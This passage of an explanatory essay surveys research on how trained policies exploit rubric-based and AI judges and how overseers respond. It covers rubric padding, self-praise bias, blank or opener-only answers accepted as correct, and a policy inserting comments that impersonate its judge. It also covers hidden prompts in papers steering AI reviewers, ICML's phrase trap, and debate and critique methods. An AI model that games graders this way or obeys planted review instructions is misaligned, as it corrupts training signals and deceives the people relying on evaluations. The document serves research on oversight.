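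The trained model behaved as these incentives would suggest. It met 42.5 percent of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6 percent, but its score on the criteria for correctness and avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 26 to 60 percent. A model can add such a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing anything about the question.

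This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't train a model on rubrics with more weight on faults to see whether its answers improved. The model may also have made the extra errors mainly because it said more. When its answers to a question met more of the criteria for including things, they contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01).

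HealthBench rubrics put more of their weight, 22.5 percent, on avoiding faults. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, which Mahmoud and colleagues consider consistent with their explanation. But the model was never trained on those rubrics, so their better balance can't explain why its answers deteriorated less. The questions may have given it less opportunity to pad its answers.

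These results give only limited support to holistic judgment, because the judges without rubrics were AI models and their judgment was not entirely holistic. They had to rate five set dimensions before giving an overall score. Their instructions told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This advice is sensible, but it comes close to telling them to prefer the untrained model. In effect, the experiment compared a detailed list of things to include with a short, general rubric that also covered faults.

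The judges without rubrics also had the advantage that nobody had trained a model to please them. If Mahmoud and colleagues had used these judges' verdicts as the reward, the policy might have found other ways to win approval, as policies trained on raters' overall preferences have done. Still, the experiment shows that a second judgment can expose a problem with the first, as Campbell had hoped.

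### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit with Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. The policy writes 16 answers to a question, and training shifts it toward the ones that score above average. The method always keeps at least three criteria and scores all 16 answers on the same ones, so the comparison between them is still fair.

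The idea resembles the Chinese experiment in which graduates didn't know which supervisor would evaluate them. A trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only when that criterion counts, but an answer that is better in many ways is likely to score well whichever criteria remain.

The mathematics shows this more precisely. Let *d* be an answer's lead over the group average on one criterion, multiplied by that criterion's weight. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped, the answer's total lead has

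*mean = (1 − f) × (sum of d)*

*variance = f(1 − f) × (sum of d²)*

Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If *f* is 0.5, both have an average lead of 3. But the standard deviation of the lead is 3 for the first answer and about 1.2 for the second, so the policy gets a much noisier signal from the first. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

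They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on other questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. They used HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table shows the scores, in percent, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

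| | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropping about 60 percent of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what mattered.

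The best scores were similar with or without dropout. A developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the right time would therefore get a much better science model (67.5) than one who used dropout but trained for too long (57.4). Dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop, which is likely if their only available score comes from the training judge. The signal that Mahmoud and colleagues found might help them decide when to stop, but neither group tested it together with dropout.

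The medical gains are also less certain than the science gains. Almost every result comes from a single training run, but the researchers ran the medical training twice for the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 over the late steps. Without dropout the model scored 23.2, so dropout gained three points in one run and nothing in the other.

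Some rubrics also contain near-duplicate criteria. In the rubric for nursemaid's elbow, several criteria reward stating the age range, in slightly different words, so dropping one leaves the others in place. If two identical criteria are dropped independently, each with a 50 percent chance, both disappear only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped or kept each group as a whole, which removes the duplicates half the time.

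They report that this raised the stronger judge's late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and subject. But the 2.8 comes from comparing the later run of each kind in the same medical setting with repeated runs. In the earlier pair, dropping criteria separately scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

Randomly dropping criteria probably can't do much about a trick that works on most of the rubric. If nearly every criterion rewards including something, a longer answer will tend to score better whichever half is left. The study also doesn't show whether the answers became better overall, because the stronger judge graded with rubrics too. It tests a remedy for the judge's leniency but mostly doesn't address missing criteria.

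### Attacking the rubric before training

Missing criteria are a familiar problem in education. Grant Wiggins, an assessment specialist quoted in *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics*, said that a rubric's criteria are wrong if a student can score highly on all of them and still do the task badly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate much the same test. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written for a question, and then repeats these steps:

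1. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. A separate judge grades the answer with the rubric to check that it really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, who doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

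The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the original rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks for this error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer in each pair was known to be better. They counted how often each method's rubrics gave that answer the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

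Both parts of the attack seem to matter. When the attacker described possible faults without writing a bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent. When it wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no deliberate faults, accuracy was 72.8 percent. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one set), so the repairs mostly made existing criteria more precise.

The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 real user questions with rubrics from each method. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though its lead was sometimes very small. On a test that adjusts for answer length, it raised the weakest model's win rate against a reference model from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, while the best competing method reached 22.8 percent. For the strongest model, RubricArmor reached 42.4 percent and the best competing method 42.2 percent.

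RubricArmor's lead held up after adjusting for length and formatting, so it probably didn't just teach models to pad their answers. The trained models also improved on HealthBench-Hard, even though they hadn't trained on its rubrics. The researchers call this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking, which is fair, since they didn't report whether reward and answer quality diverged during training, as happened in the other two studies.

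RubricArmor reintroduces overall judgment, because its quality judge has to recognize bad answers without a rubric. The researchers acknowledge that this judge's errors can end up in the revised criteria. In each of their setups, the same underlying model also wrote the original rubric, attacked it, confirmed the faults and made the repairs. If that model has learned a common medical myth as fact, it is unlikely to write an attack based on the myth or to recognize that such an attack exposes a fault.

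An answer can also be wrong in far more ways than any rubric can list. A rubric might include a criterion against placing Paris in Asia but none against putting it on the wrong river. A criterion that forbids all false statements would cover both errors, but the judge would then have to know the geography.

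## Can an AI judge be gamed as a human judge can?

AI judges did the grading in those rubric experiments, mainly because training needs more verdicts than people can give. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems, using 76,800 verdicts per run. At a minute per verdict, a person would need about eight months of full-time work. With an AI judge, a whole run took about five hours on one graphics processor.

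Like a reward model, an AI judge saves labor, but it can start from written instructions instead of a collection of human choices. The approach goes back at least to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues used AI feedback to train a model to be harmless. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues mention a widely accepted reason to expect it to work: judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

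An AI judge can also give the same answer the same grade each time and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small AI judges gave highly repeatable grades that correlated only weakly with a human panel's grades.

### How well AI judges agree with people

*Screening LLM Judges* also cites the best-known early result, that strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences on general chat questions more than 80 percent of the time. Later results depend heavily on the task.

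On a narrow question, an AI judge can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether answers committed a specific violation from a rubric. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time.

Experts comparing whole research reports agreed much less. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge matched an individual expert's choice between two reports 68 percent of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58 percent of the time. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error on the judge's figure runs from 54 to 80 percent, so the judge may not match experts any more often than they match each other.

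Medicine gave the worst results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges and specialists generally agreed on which model answered doctors' questions best, but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. For a panel of AI judges, it was −0.067, about what unrelated rankings would give.

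One reason may be that AI judges share many of their mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that the judges' scores correlated more with each other than with people's scores, by roughly 0.09 to 0.15. Mixing judges from different developers may reduce the problem, since another study found that such a panel of small models matched human ratings more closely than one large model did.

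These studies show how often a judge is wrong about answers that were not optimized to score well with it. But a policy in training can find the kinds of answers that the judge wrongly rates highly and produce more of them.

### Why training collects the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as a sum:

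*score = quality + bias + noise*

An AI judge's score can be split into quality, bias and noise. Quality is what the developer wants, bias is whatever else the judge systematically rewards, such as length or flattery, and noise varies at random from one verdict to the next. The NeurIPS chairs split reviewers' scores in a similar way, except that they would have counted a preference shared by all the reviewers as quality.

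The noise mostly cancels out over thousands of answers, as random errors do among reviewers, but the bias favors the same feature every time. Training raises the average score, whether the extra points come from quality or from bias. Points from bias are often easier to earn because one stock phrase can fit almost any answer, as with the safety disclaimers that earned points under the medical rubrics.

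Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the bias part of the reward while quality stays flat or falls. Normally nobody can observe the two parts separately, so they built a test environment, CHERRL, where they added the bias themselves. One AI judge graded each answer as usual, giving a "clean" score. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. That bonus is large, since they counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. They trained the policy on the total and tracked both parts.

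Wang and colleagues tested four biases, which rewarded specific words, a set format, blessings, and explicit self-praise. They tested each on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as the policy. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the set format in the health task. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced either one in those tasks, so training had little to reinforce.

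The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge. With the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, lower than before training. The other two biases that the model picked up on health questions removed most of the improvement, leaving it at 44.4 with the bias for specific words and 43.2 with the bias for blessings.

Another AI judge did not reliably detect the damage. After the instruction task, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues think the hacked style may happen to suit that judge.

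### What makes a bias easy to find and exploit

The policy found a bias sooner if good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency over the first 60 training steps, before any hacking, as the ratio of the feature's odds in successful answers to its odds in unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

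| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Specific words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Specific words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

When a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces both, and the policy soon produces the feature often enough to earn the bonus regularly. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the clean part of the reward discouraged it at first. The policy still learned it eventually, and it did more damage than any other bias on both tasks. A developer who stopped monitoring after 300 steps would have missed it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the order was the same within each task.

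Once the policy had found a bias, the bias seems to have spread faster when the model could easily produce the feature. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B used the specific words every time, praised itself 95 percent of the time, and got the format right 66 percent of the time. The format was also the only bias that spread slowly. It took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0.

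These results come mainly from one small model. The "clean" judge is an ordinary AI judge with no bonus added to its score, and it has biases of its own. Real biases also come mixed together, which makes them harder to trace than a single bonus.

### Blank answers that pass

An AI judge can be fooled even when it is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether a model's answer matches. Zhao and colleagues were training a model with such a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, when the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

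The researchers then tried ten such responses, including punctuation marks and a blank space, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. They also measured how closely some of the judges agreed with people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate | Agreement with people |
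|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst with a single blank space, which it accepted as the right answer to more than half of the problems in one set of high-school mathematics. A person marking homework would hardly ever do this. GPT-4o could agree closely with people and still accept "Let's solve this problem step by step." as an answer, because the agreement test used a model's ordinary attempts at the questions. Those attempts were unlikely to include an empty response, so this kind of test gives almost no evidence of how the judge treats one.

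Asking the judge to reason before deciding, and taking the majority of five verdicts, was an unreliable fix. It lowered the average false positive rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's rate from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Leaving out the question, so that the judge saw only the two answers, worked very well for some math. The larger judge's rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6 percent to zero. On general reasoning, where a judge often needs the question to grade the answer, its rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

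Retraining worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. None of the ten test responses was among the added examples, but the retrained judge rejected almost all of them almost every time, and it agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. This shows the fix carries over to similar tricks. The researchers didn't test phrases that usually end a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result.

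Newer judges are generally harder to fool with these tricks, but not all of them are. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent of problems and almost never accepted the other tricks. The other accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7 percent.

### Which weakness a policy finds first

A list of tricks that fool a judge doesn't show which of them a policy will learn. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy happens to try it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure. For a training step with *N* responses,

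*exposure = N × (how often the policy writes the trick) × (how often the judge accepts it)*

A trick's exposure is the number of times per step that it should earn a reward at the start of training. In one run, with 256 responses per step, the policy wrote "{" in 2.46 percent of its responses and the judge accepted it 69 percent of the time, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69, or about 4.3. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, 86 percent of the time, but the policy wrote it in only 0.66 percent of responses, so its exposure was about 1.5. The policy exploited "{" first, from step 40.

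"Thought process:" appeared after the brace, at step 50, and later replaced it. As in the Rubric Dropout experiments, the policy learns from how each response's reward compares with its group's average. When most responses in the group are accepted braces, another brace scores no higher than average, but a trick that the judge accepts more often still scores above it. Exposure therefore predicts which trick appears first, but not necessarily which one the policy ends up using.

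Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges and 14 types of trick. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never used the tricks on its own, so the researchers planted them in its earlier training examples at different rates. The policy came to exploit its judge in 12 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure, while the false positive rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in only 6.

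Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In these runs, the number of steps before it began was about 280 divided by the trick's exposure. The researchers then planted two tricks in each of six new runs and recorded their predictions before training. They named the right trick every time, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps but earlier than their best estimate.

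A judge that grades ordinary answers more accurately can be easier to game. Fine-tuning a model into the judge R1-Distill-Verifier raised its accuracy on the policy's own answers from 93.3 to 97.9 percent. Yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted the meaningless answer "{" on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original.

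Exploitation happened only on hard problems, for a reason that the mathematics of the reward makes clear. In a group of eight responses, an accepted response pushes the policy toward repeating it with a strength of

*√(7(1 − q) / 8q)*

where *q* is the share of the group that the judge accepts. On hard problems the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of responses, which gives 1.9. On easy ones they accepted about 64 percent, which gives 0.7. A successful trick therefore counted for much more where honest attempts usually failed. The same thing seems to have happened in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the policy mostly lacked the text it needed to answer honestly. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, which could explain some of the difference.

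The biggest limitation of this study is that the researchers planted the tricks. Before the planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses contained any of them. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, it would have rewarded a trick only about once every 36 steps, and the runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers also studied only one very small policy, on math with whole-number answers, and could detect only tricks they already knew about. A larger model might try more tricks unprompted. Zhao and colleagues found theirs in a training run that had gone wrong.

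### Hidden instructions in research papers

People also game AI judges directly. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favorably. The text was white or tiny, so a human reader would miss it, but a language model processing the file would still read it.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers and sorted the instructions into four types. Ten papers demanded a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. Three gave a detailed outline for the review, listing strengths to praise and allowing only minor, easily fixed weaknesses. The true number is probably higher, because authors could add the text to a conference submission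 and remove it before making the paper public.

An author who hides instructions in a paper exploits a model's difficulty in telling the document it should assess from the instructions it should follow, whereas flattery and padding exploit what a judge likes. A human reviewer who found a note demanding praise would probably think less of the paper. Lin cites tests in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own tests, though, hidden instructions had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for criticism.

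Some authors said they had set a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because a trap doesn't need to benefit the author. An instruction to review a different paper would expose the reviewer just as well.

The machine-learning conference ICML learned in 2025 that some submissions contained hidden instructions, after it had already chosen its papers. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls the practice scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden its reviewers to use AI. It compares the authors to someone offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. ICML found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. It let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away, but reported their authors to its oversight committee. Other conferences went further, and Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*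 (2025) quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected for containing such an instruction.

ICML then used the same weakness to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI use. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the organizers hid an instruction in every 2026 submission, telling any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the right pair by accident. They acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every case. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 of these reviewers. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly catches people who paste a paper into an AI model and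 copy out the review it produces.

NeurIPS planted similar instructions in 2026, and they misled at least one reviewer who read the papers himself. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the hidden text after converting a file to another format. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected their paper. He later told colleagues that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. The organizer of ICML's effort, however, said he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything.

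Another conference, AAAI, uses AI reviews openly. Lin reports that starting with its 2026 meeting, every paper gets an AI-generated review, without a score, alongside the human ones. An author who manipulated the AI review would gain less, because people still make the decision and can compare that review with the others.

### Probing, repeating and patching

A developer can probe an AI judge far more thoroughly than a human one. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 tricks on 471 problems with seven judges, for a total of about 46,000 verdicts, and their audits took about 12 hours on one processor. Human raters would get tired and soon realize they were being tested. The policy also benefits, because the judge can grade as many attempts as training requires.

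An AI judge also repeats its mistakes more consistently than human judges do. Two conference committees often disagree about the same paper, so a trick that impresses one may fail with the other. Copies of an AI judge share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one can reliably earn reward. A person who had to grade two hundred responses in a row that each contained only a brace would probably report the problem, but an AI judge usually sees each response separately and cannot notice the pattern.

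Developers can use another AI system to detect hacking. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares answers from early and late in training and estimates when hacking began, without seeing the clean scores. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs in which hacking occurred. Simpler monitors, which examined training one step at a time, failed to detect hacking in three of those six runs.

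AI judges are also easier to patch, since retraining one improves every copy, whereas each human rater has to learn about a trick separately. But a patch removes only the tricks its designers had in mind and others much like them. In two of their runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the first trick the policy had exploited and retrained it from the same starting point. The policy exploited a different trick, and the block had delayed the exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

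## When does a judge catch what the number misses?

Human raters, rubrics and AI judges all make mistakes that someone can exploit, but a fallible judge can still improve on a fallible metric. How much the judge helps depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the metric, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

### Picking the best of a hundred

A foundation has 100 applications and can fund one. Their true quality follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The foundation can't see quality, only a metric that adds an independent error with the same spread:

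*metric = quality + error*

If the foundation could see quality directly, it would pick the best application, and the best of 100 draws from this distribution averages 2.51. The metric's scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to that variance, so on average only half of the winning score, or 1.77, is quality, and the rest is error.

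The same reasoning works for any score whose error has variance *s*. The winning score averages 2.51 × √(1 + *s*), and a share of 1/(1 + *s*) of it is quality, which gives

*expected quality of the winner = 2.51 / √(1 + s)*

Now suppose a judge also scores every application, with errors as large as the metric's, and the foundation averages the two scores. If the judge's errors have a correlation of *ρ* with the metric's, the error in the average has a variance of (1 + *ρ*)/2.

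| How the foundation chooses | Error variance | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| By true quality | 0 | 2.51 |
| By the metric alone | 1 | 1.77 |
| Metric and judge, independent errors | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| Metric and judge, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.82 |
| Metric and a judge with twice the error variance, independent errors | 0.75 | 1.90 |

A judge helps by making different errors from the metric. The judge whose errors correlate with the metric's improves the choice only about a sixth as much as the independent judge, though the two are equally accurate. Even a judge with twice the error variance improves the choice more than the correlated judge, provided its errors are independent of the metric's.

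Independence also makes a judge's disagreement with the metric informative. The application that wins on the metric has an average metric score of 3.55. An independent judge would give it about 1.77, while the judge with correlated errors would give it about 3.19 and see little wrong. Campbell's rule of investigating when people on the spot contradict the figures helps little when the judge rarely contradicts them.

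The example assumes that applicants don't respond to the judge. Real applicants who know a judge's tastes will exploit the judge's errors, as they already exploit the metric's. If one trick, such as making an application longer, raises both scores, the errors become correlated even if they were independent before anyone had a reason to try it.

The example also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large ones almost never happen. If each applicant instead has a 1 percent chance of having found an exploit that adds 10 points to the metric, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the hundred has it. An applicant with the exploit will almost certainly win, despite usually being of average quality, so the winner's expected quality falls from 1.77 to about 0.77.

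Averaging in an independent judge suits small, common errors but does little about heavy-tailed ones like these, which are rare and enormous. Half of 10 points is still 5, while the best honest application averages only about 3.1 on the combined score. A judge who recognized the exploit and could reject the application outright would help far more.

### What makes a judge err differently

A judge is most likely to make different errors from a metric if they know something it leaves out. The programmers who maintain open-source software know things about a proposed change that automated tests don't measure, such as whether other people will be able to work with the code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compared such programmers' judgment with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code by running tests. According to daily.dev, four maintainers from three projects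 reviewed 296 changes written by AI models. They would have accepted changes at a rate averaging 24 percentage points below the automated score, and would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. LeadDev puts that share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

Some of the code was poorly written, some broke other parts of the software, and some failed at its main task despite passing. Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review changes written by people and adjusted the results accordingly. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. It concludes that forecasters should treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence.

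METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already compared tests with holistic judgment on a smaller scale. Its researchers checked AI agents' work on 18 real tasks for five kinds of failure and asked whether a project could accept it without substantial extra effort. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of poor formatting, missing tests or low general quality. METR warns that the sample is too small for the exact figures to be taken seriously.

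Judges also need enough time and access to the relevant sources, which the raters with three minutes per story lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two answers to questions about stories they hadn't read. Without help, people chose correctly 60 percent of the time. In an earlier study, people who could read the story got 89 percent of similarly hard questions right.

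Judges can miss errors even when they have plenty of time, though. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. They still missed many bugs that an AI model caught. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote short reviews, but also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries and some bugs were hard to find.

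A judge should also have no stake in the verdict. McAleese and colleagues' contractors sometimes rated reviews they had written themselves, and typically rated those reviews higher than independent raters did. The contractors were biased even though they had much less at stake than a teacher has in a student's university place. The researchers didn't let anyone rate their own work in the final evaluation for this reason.

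Finally, the verdict is more reliable if nobody trains or pays the judged party based on it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind show how quickly a judge can otherwise become unreliable. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on math problems, using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to correctness.

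The judge never changed, but the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated it. About 90 percent of responses contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A developer can therefore benefit from keeping some judges out of training. OpenAI's expert testers were kept out, and they sensed that something was off about GPT-4o. But if a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one its testers like best, it still selects for whatever they overrate, much as companies could on LMArena.

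### Debate and written critiques

Few judges meet all of these conditions, especially when a model knows more than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The researchers assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side should have an advantage.

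Khan and colleagues tested this with science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote up to 150 words in favor of its assigned answer, without seeing the other's argument for that round. A tool marked quotations that appeared in the story, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only those.

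For comparison, the researchers tried consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and takes questions. The adviser argued for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than chance.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Selecting more persuasive arguments made debate more accurate, because it helped debaters with the correct answer more than their opponents. Letting people ask the debaters questions made no difference. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

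Much of this success may depend on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct. Their debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they had read the text, whereas a future model might reason in ways the judge can't follow. Where a developer can give the judge the source itself, that works better than debate. An AI judge with access to the story was right 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent with debate.

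A written critique is a simpler kind of help. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code:

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractors rated the critiques, and the critic trained on those ratings through ordinary RLHF.

A critic trained on human ratings could learn to write critiques that only sound insightful. Adding known bugs reduces this risk, because the contractors can check whether a critique found them. When the researchers trained critics without the added bugs, the contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

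On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the deliberately added bugs than contractors did. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code, and asked people to look again wherever it reported a problem. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater judged "flawless" answers similarly poor only 6 percent of the time. Part of this difference may be because CriticGPT selected weaker answers for review, which is also useful.

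CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques were about as thorough as the model alone and made fewer false claims. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether models trained with such help produce better code. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings, which might make training worse.

### Does the help still work with stronger models?

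*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Joshua Engels and colleagues, which suggests that oversight becomes harder as the overseen system becomes stronger. Success declined in all four games, though debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability.

Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Unlike the judges in the story experiment, these could see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic chose its own side, so it never had to argue against its own assessment of the solution.

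Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, which matters most in training because a false positive rewards a bad answer. Two of the strongest pairings improved: Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash.

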